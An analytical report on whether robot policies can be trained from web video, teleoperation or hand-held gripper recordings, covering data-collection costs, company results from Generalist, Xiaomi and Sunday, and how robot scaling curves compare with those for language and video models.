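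Before these results, OpenAI had expected web video to play a much larger part. It told Shao (2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*) that its researchers had planned at the start of the year to build on video models such as Sora, which must implicitly capture some physics to produce realistic clips. They then found that Astra could control robots directly. 宋 adds that OpenAI skipped the step of training another model on the outputs of an internal video model (distillation). In November the company moved its robotics researchers into the main research team. It was also under pressure to cut costs and had already dropped Sora, so the decision wasn't based only on scientific findings about video.

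Astra's results count against 1X's argument that a robot model should start from predicting video, at least for short tasks where time doesn't matter. If Astra was trained only on ordinary text, pictures and perhaps video from the web, general web data is enough for a robot to do basic jobs without any robot training. That would be the best evidence yet for the abundance argument, although the abundant data would not be video alone.

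If Vedder is right that the training also included first-person human video and teleoperation data, those recordings may have been essential. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not mention them, and the outside tests of the model's abilities do not show what it was trained on. 数智前线 calls Astra a model that was not made for robots, but that could be true whether or not Vedder is right, since a general model can be trained on some robot data.

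The pattern of successes doesn't answer the question either. A model that puts a block in a bowl 19 times in 20 and a puzzle piece in its slot twice in 20 has the same weakness as policies trained on human video, but slow decisions and poor depth perception could also cause it. OpenAI could find out by training a smaller copy of Astra without the recordings and testing it on the same block and bowl.

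## Could data collected with robots or hand-held grippers catch up?

Nearly every policy built on human or web video was also trained on robot recordings. If robot data became cheap enough, developers would have little reason to use video, in which hand positions have to be estimated and fingertips can be hidden. Developers can also record a gripper's movements without a robot, by using a hand-held gripper, and several companies now do this on a large scale.

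### What an hour of teleoperation costs

A robot station that runs eight hours a day for 250 days a year, with no time lost, produces 2,000 usable hours. At that rate, a million hours takes 500 station-years and about 500 operator-years, because each robot needs a person steering it. A company with 500 stations could match the size of NVIDIA's Human-1M in a year.

Real stations produce much less. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, published in July 2026 by the newsletter Inside China's Machine, estimates their output using figures from AgiBot's data factory. A reporter watched one drinks-making station there record about 200 clips in a day. Clips in AgiBot World average 10.7 seconds, so 200 of them last about 36 minutes. Across the factory, some 100 robots had produced about a million clips in nine months, or 6.6 minutes per robot per day. The newsletter attributes the difference to scene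 changes, breakdowns and staffing gaps.

| Assumed output | Usable hours per robot per year | Robot-years for a million hours | Wages and robot, per usable hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time lost | 2,000 | 500 | About 75 yuan |
| Busy AgiBot station, running every day | About 220 | 4,600 | 740–890 yuan |
| Average AgiBot robot | About 40 | 25,000 | 3,990–4,800 yuan |

The last column includes an operator's pay of 21 to 26 yuan an hour and the 308,100-yuan price of a humanoid, spread over three years. It excludes premises, annotation and quality checks. At about $3 to 20 yuan, a million hours would cost about $11 million if no time were lost, $110–130 million at the busy station's rate, and $600–720 million at the factory's average.

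Both AgiBot rates are uncertain. Making a drink may well take longer than 10.7 seconds, in which case the busy station recorded more than 36 minutes. The factory average includes the first months of operation, and the cost estimate includes a full day's wages for every robot, though nobody may have been assigned to the idle ones, so the true cost is probably below the bottom row. The newsletter puts the selling price at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, and Chen, in *Hype or real cash flow*, reports that AgiBot's data can fetch several hundred. Those prices fit the middle row, unless data factories are selling at a loss, which is possible according to the newsletter.

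Commissioned video is not much cheaper once it has been prepared for training. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who told ChinaTalk that an hour of video costs about 100 yuan to record and another 500 to 700 to prepare. Preparation is more than four-fifths of the total, so cheaper cameras or lower wages for filming would hardly change the price. Scroll.in reports that a woman in China who films her own chores earns only 20 yuan an hour.

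A prepared hour of video costs 600 to 800 yuan, almost as much as an hour from the busy robot station. Video is still better value, because the robot figure excludes annotation and because an hour of human video contains more than five times as many separate trajectories, by Ma and colleagues' counts. But video's price advantage is far smaller than its advantage in the number of hours that exist.

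The estimate for video comes from one person and may already be out of date. The startup Memories.ai says its contributors recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing its platform, and that it aims for more than 10 million by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). At the expert's figure of 100 yuan an hour, recording a million hours would have cost about $15 million, nearly all of the $16 million the company has raised. Fully preparing the video would have cost another $75–105 million. So either the company records far more cheaply than the expert's figure, customers are paying for much of the work, or the claimed number of hours is too high.

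The cost per hour also doesn't reflect how expensive it is to collect varied data. At a site in Shandong, collectors repeat one sequence of actions more than a thousand times in a single set-up. Lin and colleagues found that extra demonstrations stopped helping after about 50 for each combination of place and object, so most of those repeats probably do little for generalisation. To record in a new kitchen, a teleoperation company has to take a robot there, while a video company only has to find someone who cooks.

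### A gap of 100,000 years

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the warehouse robotics company Ambi Robotics. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimated that a person would need roughly 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings, collected in under a year. At that pace, it would take about 100,000 years to collect as much robot data.

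In hours, this compares 876 million with 8,760, and the smaller figure is close to the size of the π0 corpus. The ratio was reasonable for 2025, but the waiting time is right only if the pace of collection stays the same. At the 10,000 hours a week that the robotics company Generalist reported in November 2025, the wait falls to about 1,700 years. At the million hours a month that Memories.ai reports, it falls to 73 years. Neither company is mainly recording robots, so these figures don't refute Goldberg's point about teleoperation, but they show how much the wait depends on what counts as robot data.

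It is also unclear why a robot should need as many hours of data as a person would need to read a language model's training text. The founder of Mifeng, a Chinese data platform, estimates that a broadly capable robot model needs about 100 million hours, roughly a ninth of Goldberg's figure, but neither number comes from an experiment with robots. The founder also runs AgiBot's data collection and profits from the shortage.

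Goldberg puts the total amount of video on YouTube at about 35,000 years, or 307 million hours. People upload 500 hours a minute, which adds up to that much in 14 months, so the true total must be several times larger. Goldberg's main objection to video is that the movements recovered from it are inexact, but the 2026 experiments showed that they are still useful for pretraining.

As a remedy, Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. Engineers would build them from separate modules for jobs such as seeing, planning a path and controlling the arm, and could test and repair each module on its own. Learned models would handle the parts that engineers can't specify. A robot built this way could be reliable enough to sell, and every hour of paid work would add to its training data. When it got stuck, a remote operator would help, as Waymo's staff do for its driverless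 taxis.

Ambi's parcel-sorting machines have collected 22 years of data (about 193,000 hours) in four years, while handling more than 100 million packages. That is eight times the amount of teleoperation data used for GR00T 2. But all of it comes from sorting parcels, where, as Goldberg says, the objects vary but the task and surroundings change little. Ambi has used the data to help its machines learn to stack packages, which extends the data's use to a new task, but one still very different from tidying a bedroom.

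A review by the research group Epoch AI suggests that this limit is general. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed eleven tasks that involve handling objects. Only one, picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility in warehouses, had reached full commercial use. Roboticists they interviewed put its reliability above 99%. Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom worked reasonably well in controlled tests. Robots could do the other seven tasks, from watering plants to cooking, only with serious limits or only in part.

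 That makes seven tasks at which robots were not yet dependable even in a laboratory.

Robots working outside homes therefore collect data with little variety, and a robot has to work in a home before it can collect data there. Rivière and Denain say the main bottleneck is the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks. The review dates from February 2026, and robots have improved since, especially at laundry.

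### Recording the gripper without the robot

Hand-held grippers avoid much of this problem. *AoE* (2026), which compares ways of collecting data, puts the equipment for one person at more than $50,000 for teleoperation and $300 to $800 for a hand-held gripper. One teleoperation set-up costs as much as gripper kits for 60 to 160 people, who could each work in a different building.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports more than 100,000 hours of data collected this way in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoor spaces. A companion page, Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), gives the number of scenarios as more than 1,700. The recordings were cut into equal segments, and a vision-language model, rather than people, described how the gripper and objects changed in each one. The policy then learned which movements lead from the current scene to the one described. Software labelled the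 whole collection in about two weeks, so preparation need not cost 500 yuan an hour when the equipment has already measured the movement.

The developers then post-trained the model on about 10,000 hours of other data to adapt it to real robots and ordinary instructions. More than 7,200 of those hours came from Xiaomi's own robots. The finished model therefore relied on more robot data than all but a few collections held two years earlier.

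To measure the effect of scale, they pretrained copies of the model on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data. Error on held-out recordings fell as the hours increased, although the two smallest datasets led to overfitting. They then gave every copy the same post-training and tested it on four tasks from that training, including storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in new rooms with new objects.

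Without gripper pretraining, the robot succeeded in 26% of attempts. The success rate rose to 53% with 2,500 hours of pretraining data, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, it rose by about 24 points per tenfold increase in data, close to the 23 points JD's policy gained from first-person video under altered conditions. The curve stops at 20,000 hours, so it doesn't show what the other 80,000 contributed.

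Larger models also did better. With 20,000 hours of pretraining data, the success rate rose from 61% for the smallest model to 75% for the middle one and 79% for the largest. For new tasks, the developers fine-tuned the post-trained model on an average of fewer than ten hours of demonstrations per task. It then succeeded in 75% of 40 attempts at jobs such as refilling a printer, compared with 40% for π0.5. The model had already trained on thousands of hours of data from Xiaomi's robots, so this result can't be attributed to the gripper data alone.

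### Half a million hours at Generalist

Generalist has collected more data. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported training on 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. By April 2026, according to its *GEN-1*, the total had passed half a million hours. That growth matches the 10,000 hours a week the company had announced.

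The earlier account mentions both data-collection devices and robots as sources, while the later one says that neither model's pretraining included robot data and that the data came from people wearing low-cost devices. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes human demonstrations recorded with a pair of hand-held grippers, so most of the corpus probably comes from similar equipment.

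For GEN-0, Generalist fitted the prediction error after post-training to

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. More pretraining also raised success on real robots in blind comparisons. The best results, up to 99%, still needed more than 550 hours of recordings of the task itself.

GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task. On three jobs (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), average success was 19% for a model without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 also used more computation, better algorithms, reinforcement learning and new techniques for running the model. The robot had also practised these jobs and did them repeatedly,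 so the results show reliability more than generalisation.

The evaluation of GEN-1.5 comes closer to testing new tasks. Its developer, Generalist, put a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's short-term memory, without any further training. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time. This rose to 83% after a brief round of training on five minutes of demonstrations per task. Generalist did not design the pretraining data around these tasks, but some of its nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes probably contained similar actions.

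Generalist also concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence for this is weak. It compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers, and their prediction errors differed by less than 5%. It doesn't say how many hours each dataset contains. Combining two kinds of data from one supplier also produced a higher error than using either alone.

### Laundry in unfamiliar homes

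Better evidence comes from Sunday, a company that makes a home robot called Memo. People record Sunday's training data by wearing a glove, which varunnair191587 describes as working like a hand-held gripper and measuring movements as they happen. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the robot folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes it had not seen before.

The figure comes from the company's own test, though the company fixed the scoring rules in advance, had a second person review every grade and published the videos. The test covered nine types of garment and left out socks and underwear. A typical fold took more than two minutes. At a 99.1% success rate, about one in six baskets of 20 garments would include at least one failure.

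Sunday also pretrained versions of the model on different shares of its data, gave each the same post-training, and tested them 50 times in familiar conditions and 50 times with new surroundings and garments.

| Share of pretraining data | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

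A test in familiar conditions would have shown almost none of the benefit. Most of the gain came from the first eighth of the data, and the rest added 10 points. A perfect score in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 94%, so the gap may not have closed completely. Sunday reports the amount of data in percentages rather than hours, so its curve can't be compared with Xiaomi's.

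In another experiment, Sunday pretrained models on subsets of the data chosen either at random or for quality. The model pretrained on the best eighth succeeded in 75.6% of attempts, compared with 64.1% for the one pretrained on a random half, which contained four times as many recordings. Sunday doesn't define quality precisely, so its selection may have favoured variety, clean movements or both. All these results concern one task.

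### Failure, recovery and reliability

Recordings of skilled people mostly show them succeeding, and extra hours of video only partly make up for this. varunnair191587 argues that they can't, because a clip never shows what would have happened if the person had grasped the cup an inch to the left. A large and varied collection will include someone else grasping a similar cup there, but people seldom fumble a cup in the ways a robot does. The same is true of people holding grippers or steering robots.

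A robot's own attempts supply those mistakes. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a way to learn from them. They pretrained three models on human video: one chose movements, one predicted their results, and one judged how close a scene was to success. When the robot failed, software went back to a point where the robot could still recover, proposed several corrections and predicted the outcome of each. It kept the most promising one as a training example, so nobody had to demonstrate the correction.

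After practice, success rose from 40% to 81% across seven tasks on two robots. On five tasks, the policy that began with human video reached 85.3%, while π0.5, which had extensive robot pretraining, reached 88.0% after the same kind of practice. The percentages are consistent with 75 attempts per method, which would be too few to tell which policy was better. Learning from failure therefore made up for much of the missing robot data, and models trained on human video made this learning possible.

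Reinforcement learning uses attempts more directly by rewarding whatever leads to success. Vedder argues that it is needed because a policy that only imitates can confuse what accompanies an action with what makes it succeed. For example, if operators always pause before closing the gripper, a policy may learn to close it after any pause. Imitation training doesn't penalise this as long as the predicted movements look right, but a reward for lifting a cup does. Practice can also help a robot outperform its demonstrations. Generalist partly credits learning from experience for GEN-1 folding a box in about 12 seconds, faster than in its demonstrations.

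Real attempts are slow and sometimes break things, so Vedder wants most of this practice to happen in simulation. Goldberg objects that simulations don't model contact accurately enough for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Robots now practise some assembly jobs in simulation, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2025. But running a simulation for longer doesn't add to the variety of objects and places in it.

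Simulation may also be useful for demonstrating tasks to a model that wasn't trained on simulated data. Generalist recorded a task in a simulator and gave GEN-1.5 that recording as its only demonstration, and the model then carried out the task on a real robot. Its pretraining had included no simulated data.

Some precise tasks need less data than this. The designer of a set of household challenges for robots said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that turning a key had seemed to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did it using only cameras, after people had steered them through the task hundreds of times. Rivière and Denain point out that the company has not shown the skill working on other locks. A few hours of robot data can therefore teach a robot a precise movement, but the skill may not transfer to other objects.

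### Does the plentiful source have to be web video?

On this evidence, the most plentiful source of data doesn't decide how well robots generalise. Xiaomi's robots improved in unfamiliar rooms with 20,000 hours of gripper data, and Sunday's robot went from 14% to 90% in new conditions with an eighth of its glove data. Both companies needed a way to record many homes and objects cheaply, with movements accurate enough for a robot to use, but neither needed as much footage as YouTube has.

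Teleoperation alone is unlikely to catch up with web video, because moving robots between thousands of homes would be expensive even if every station ran without interruption. Hand-held devices have a better chance. Generalist is adding about half a million hours of data a year, which is within the range estimated for usable first-person video of handwork on YouTube. The Chinese robot company Xinghaitu aims for 10 million hours of real-world data over three years, according to Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026), though its target may include several kinds of recording.

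Web video keeps two advantages. It includes jobs that nobody thought to commission, whereas developers collecting their own data would have to know that robots needed to learn each job, then pay people to record it. It also shows bare hands doing things that a two-pronged gripper can't, such as rolling a screw between the fingers.

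## Can these trends be compared with scaling in language and video models?

At the prices quoted for commissioned video, recording and preparing ten million hours would cost roughly a billion dollars. Developers of language models make spending decisions of that size by extrapolating scaling laws from cheaper training runs on small models. Robot developers have begun to fit similar curves to hours of human video. But each curve is based on only a handful of training runs, and the models must control robots after learning from video of people.

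### Two formulas

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted the results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's error in predicting held-out text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra error from using a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra error from using finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

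The form has lasted better than the original constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a published figure and fitted them again. They got

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366,

whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had put E at 1.69 and β at 0.285. The original fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit. The old constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter and the new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had actually used for their own model, Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results also hold under three different ways of counting parameters.

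The data exponent, β, is still unsettled. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports a β of 0.46 from a fit to 217 of the runs. Ten times as much text would cut the data term by 48% with the original exponent, 57% with Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent and 65% with this one.

For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula predicts an error made up of a floor of 1.82, about 0.08 from the model's finite size, and about 0.08 from the finite data. Ten times as much text would lower the error by 0.043, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.018.

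Robot papers often use a simpler formula,

L = a − b ln D,

where D is hours of video, a is the error at one hour, and b sets the slope. Every tenfold increase in hours lowers the error by 2.3b, however much video the model has already seen. That can't continue forever, because the line eventually drops below zero. A real curve would have to flatten before that, at whatever error remains when a scene doesn't determine the next movement. The formula also fails at the other end, since it gives an infinite error for a model with no human video at all.

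Over a short range, though, a power law with a small exponent can be almost indistinguishable from a logarithmic line. If D is the number of hours of data, D^(−β) equals e^(−β ln D), which is close to 1 − β ln D when β ln D is small, and this approximation is a straight line when plotted against ln D.

### From 5,000 hours to a million

In *HumanScale*, the error on new tasks fell from 0.0234 after pretraining on 100 hours of human video to 0.0204 after 5,000 hours. Ma and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the errors across all their dataset sizes, with an R² of 0.94 for new tasks and 0.86 for practised ones. The error was still clearly falling at 5,000 hours, and they suggest that more video may reduce it further.

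The curves below pass through only the two endpoints and are not the paper's fit, but they are enough to show how much a forecast depends on the choice of formula. For the logarithmic line, b = (0.0234 − 0.0204)/ln 50 ≈ 0.00077. For a power law without a floor, the exponent is ln(0.0234/0.0204)/ln 50 ≈ 0.035. The last curve is a power law with a floor, using an exponent of 0.366 taken from text scaling.

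| Curve | Error at 1,000 hours | Error at a million hours | Fall from 5,000 to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.0269 − 0.00077 ln D | 0.0216 | 0.0163 | 20% |
| L = 0.0275 D^(−0.035) | 0.0216 | 0.0169 | 17% |
| L = 0.0195 + 0.0213 D^(−0.366) | 0.0212 | 0.0196 | 4% |

The data can't distinguish the first two curves, which differ by about 0.00005 at 1,000 hours, and their forecasts for a million hours are also close. The third curve, by contrast, forecasts almost no improvement from 995,000 more hours. There is no particular reason for robots to share an exponent with text, but the fit doesn't rule it out. If errors followed the third curve exactly, a logarithmic line through its values at 100, 1,000 and 5,000 hours would have an R² of 0.97, which is higher than the 0.94 that Ma and colleagues obtained.

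The line that Zheng and colleagues fitted to EgoScale stops being plausible much sooner. Their formula, L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D, makes more sense if D is in thousands of hours. On that reading, L reaches zero at about 3 million hours, though the printed constants are rounded, so the point could be anywhere from 0.8 million to 18 million. At a million hours L is 0.0033, less than a quarter of its value at 20,000. Zheng and colleagues decline to extrapolate beyond their own range, which seems wise. DYNA-2's error on human video, measured differently on a different model, fell by only about 12% between 1,000 and a million hours.

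Language researchers have the same problem, even with far more data points. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of language-model runs and searched for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. They compared the curves' predictions at 300 times the largest computation in each set. To reach the same target error, the most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much computation as the most optimistic one. Part of that spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. Going from 5,000 hours to a million is a 200-fold extrapolation.

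### How many tokens are in an hour of video?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and developers now train large language models on tens of trillions. To put video on the same scale, someone has to decide how many frames to keep and how many tokens to use for each. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, a million hours is

1,000,000 × 3,600 × 256 ≈ 0.92 trillion tokens.

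That is three times as much as GPT-3's training text and a small fraction of a current model's. Other reasonable choices give very different totals. The table includes two settings from recent video models, described in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Choice | Tokens per second | Tokens in a million hours |
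|---|---|---|
| One frame a second, 256 tokens each | 256 | 0.92 trillion |
| Five frames a second, 300 tokens each, as in *RoboJEPA* at low resolution | 1,500 | 5.4 trillion |
| Guo and colleagues' compression of small 24-frame-a-second video | About 6,400 | 23 trillion |
| Thirty frames a second, 256 tokens each | 7,680 | 28 trillion |

The 23,500 hours of teleoperation used to train NVIDIA's GR00T 2 come to 22 billion tokens by the first method, a fourteenth of GPT-3's training text, and 650 billion by the last, more than twice GPT-3's training text. A year of YouTube uploads, even at one frame a second, comes to about 240 trillion tokens, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion for all good, accessible text.

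The rule of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't carry over to video either. DreamZero's video generator has 14 billion parameters, so the rule gives 280 billion tokens. That is 304,000 hours of video at the lowest token rate in the table, but about 12,000 hours at Guo and colleagues' rate.

Most of the extra tokens at high frame rates repeat earlier ones. A cup that stands on a counter for a minute appears in 60 frames at one frame a second and in 1,800 at thirty. The faster rate does capture the instant when fingers close on an object, which a robot needs. Separate recordings also overlap. *Physical AI* points out that robot trajectories are so correlated that much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data.

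In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the quantity of distinct footage matters when the amount of training stays the same. They trained a generator with 135 million parameters on 12.5 million short driving clips, drawn from pools of different sizes. Cutting the pool from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the error by only 4%, from 0.0939 to 0.0980, even though each clip was repeated nearly 200 times. The error rose sharply only when the pool was cut to 5.5 hours and each clip was repeated almost 2,000 times.

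Besnier and colleagues suggest that repeating clips remains useful because the training method adds new random noise each time the model sees a clip. The 55 hours of driving footage may also have already contained most of what such a small model could learn from 5,500 hours. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The researchers expect new footage to matter more for larger models that train for longer.

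### Pretraining on people, testing on robots

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on text and tested them on more text. A robot developer who pretrains a model on human video wants to know how well it controls a robot, so a closer comparison is with language models trained on one kind of text and then used on another.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code and measured their error on other Python code. They compared each model with one of the same size trained only on Python. The *effective data transferred* is the extra Python that the Python-only model would have needed to match the pretrained one. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the effective data transferred was about 1,000 times the size of the fine-tuning set.

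When fine-tuning data was scarce, the results followed

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Doubling the Python data therefore raises D_T by only 13%, so pretraining adds the most relative to the fine-tuning data when that data is scarce. When half of the pretraining data was code in other languages, k rose elevenfold and α fell to 0.096. For a robot, human video corresponds roughly to the ordinary text, and recordings from other robots to the code in other languages.

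The same idea applies to the cooking videos used by Li, Prakash and colleagues. For a policy that already had 250 robot demonstrations per task, the videos were worth another 250. For a policy with only 150, they were worth about 200, based on linear interpolation between the robot-only results at 250 and 500 demonstrations. The videos therefore multiplied the effective amount of robot data by about 2.3 at 150 demonstrations and by 2 at 250. The multiplier falls as robot data grows, as it does for Python, but the margins of error are wide and the number of places rose along with the number of demonstrations. Li, Prakash and colleagues also measured success, whereas Hernandez and colleagues measured error.

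Pretraining can also hurt performance. When trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models did better without pretraining on text. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification* and compare it to starting training from a bad position that the model can't fully leave. They saw it only when Python was plentiful, and few robot developers have plentiful robot data.

Their formula leaves out the amount of pretraining data, so it can't show what another 100,000 hours of human video would be worth. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested one that includes it:

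L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E.

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. G is the *transfer gap*, the part of the error that only fine-tuning data can reduce, however long the pretraining. Barnett fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on five small datasets, starting from 15 points in its pretraining. The gap ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for biographies from an invented universe.

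The fitted constants imply that more fine-tuning data would help more for the biographies, while more pretraining would help more for the mathematics papers. After all 143,000 pretraining steps, the term A × p^(−α) had shrunk to about 0.05 for the biographies. Unlimited further pretraining would therefore remove only 2% of the reducible error, while doubling the fine-tuning data would remove 8%. For the mathematics papers, unlimited further pretraining would remove about 20%, and doubling the fine-tuning data would remove 4%.

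The gap depends on more than how different two datasets look. Barnett expected a large gap for the genome of a house cat, but it was 0.55, smaller than the gap for a set of corporate emails already in the model's pretraining data. Barnett attributes this to the genome containing little that a model can learn, so that most of its error counts as irreducible.

If human video transfers to robots as this formula describes, the curve for a fixed amount of robot data is a power law with a floor, like the last row of the extrapolation table. The height of the floor depends on the robot data. None of the human-video experiments described so far has estimated the gap, because most groups fixed the number of robot demonstrations and varied only the hours of video. Another million hours of video of people cooking could be a good purchase if the gap is small, but spending the same money on robot demonstrations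 would help the robot more if the gap is large.

### Data, model size and computation together

A curve that flattens as data grows may also reflect a model that is too small. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the error of a model with N parameters can't fall below E + A/N^α, however much data it receives. Besnier and colleagues trained models on driving footage and estimated the level that error would approach as training continued. It was 0.147 for a model with 1.6 million parameters and 0.078 for one with 1.1 billion. A developer who tested only the smaller model might have concluded that more footage wouldn't help.

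Robot researchers seldom vary data, model size and computation together. *Mind to Hand* (2025) explains that robot data is expensive and that model size usually depends on which existing language or vision model researchers choose, so its experiment holds the size fixed. Fixing the size could hide a large effect. For text and Python, Hernandez and colleagues calculated that making a model ten times larger helped about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data. Xiaomi varied model size, and its larger models did better on the same gripper recordings.

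The best balance between model size and data may also differ between fields. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate for language models, but *Physical AI* lists an experiment with 500,000 hours of driving in which the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the data. Using separate terms for size and data is also an approximation, since *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a better fit for language models when the formula lets the two interact.

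Language formulas also omit the cost of collecting data, because they only divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. As *Physical AI* notes, collecting robot data takes robots, operators and resets, none of which is counted in the computing budget. A robot laboratory that followed the language recipe could divide its computation perfectly and still collect the wrong recordings. *Teach and Grow* (2026) adds that existing robot scaling laws don't describe a robot that keeps learning after deployment.

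### Do video generators follow similar curves?

Video models follow similar curves, at least in their training error. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, fitted the same kind of formula as Hoffmann and colleagues, with terms for model size, training tokens and a minimum error. The exponents were 0.32 for size and 0.29 for data, close to the original ones for text. The researchers used models with up to 260 million parameters to predict the errors of two larger ones, with 0.72 and 1.07 billion, to within 0.15%. All the models were small and worked at low resolution. The fit also depended on choosing good training settings for each run, and video models are more sensitive to these settings than language models are.

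Besnier and colleagues extrapolated further. From more than 200 runs with models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, they predicted that a 9-billion-parameter model would have an error of 0.0753. Its actual error was 0.0781, which is 3.6% higher. That percentage makes the prediction look more accurate than it was, because much of the error is a floor that no model can remove. The 9-billion-parameter model improved on the 1.1-billion-parameter one by 0.0047, less than two-thirds of the predicted 0.0075. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lower learning rate, which they needed to keep the large model's training stable.

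A lower error doesn't guarantee a correct video. Guo and colleagues tested this with simulated videos of a 2×2 Rubik's Cube, filmed by a fixed camera that shows three of its six faces. The model receives the first image and a list of nine turns, and must generate the resulting video. Colours go out of view and return, so the model must keep track of the faces it can't see, much as a robot must allow for fingertips hidden behind a cup. The researchers could check every coloured square against the simulator.

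The prediction error followed a rough power law. After 1.5 million training videos, a model with a billion parameters had a lower error than one with 70 million, but it got all the visible colours right in only 3.7% of the frames checked, compared with 41.0% for the smaller model. With more training, the large model reached 83.7%. Within a single model size, lower error generally went with more correct frames. The error was misleading mainly for comparisons between sizes, which developers would use to decide what to build. Cowling had the same problem when comparing different kinds of policy.

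Changing what the model learned to predict helped more than making it larger. Guo and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters to predict both the video and the cube's colours, and its share of correct frames rose from 31.1% to 67.3%. A video-only model with 550 million parameters needed about 30 times as much computation to do equally well. A kitchen has no such list of colours to predict, so this exact method won't transfer to robots.

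Zholus and colleagues provide the best link between these curves and success on robots. Their RoboJEPA model extends V-JEPA 2 and plans in the same way, by searching for movements that lead towards a picture of the goal. They trained versions with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot activity from 23 public datasets, with no human video.

They fitted four formulas to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and checked each against the two larger sizes. The best one was a power law whose exponent changes with computation,

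L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and γ sets how quickly the exponent changes. On held-out recordings from real robots, it missed the larger models' errors by 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law. The formulas also disagreed about the floor. For simulated kitchens, the ordinary power law put it at 0.075 and the better-fitting one at 0.171. A developer using the first would expect large gains from more computation, whereas the second implies that the models are already close to their limit.

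For simple tasks, such as moving the gripper to a given position, performance in simulation rose with computation as the error fell. The link was weak for reaching around an obstacle, where a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. The researchers then changed the last phase of training, using sharper images and having the models predict ten steps ahead instead of two. After that, performance on the obstacle task rose steadily with computation. No model succeeded at pushing an object towards a target until training had used about 10^22 operations, so a curve fitted to smaller models would have predicted failure at every size.

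On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking something up and placing it elsewhere. The model half its size succeeded in 60%, 30% and 21%.

The change in training also lowered the fitted error floor. Some of the error that had seemed irreducible came from training the models to look only two steps ahead, and no amount of extra computation under the old method would have revealed that.
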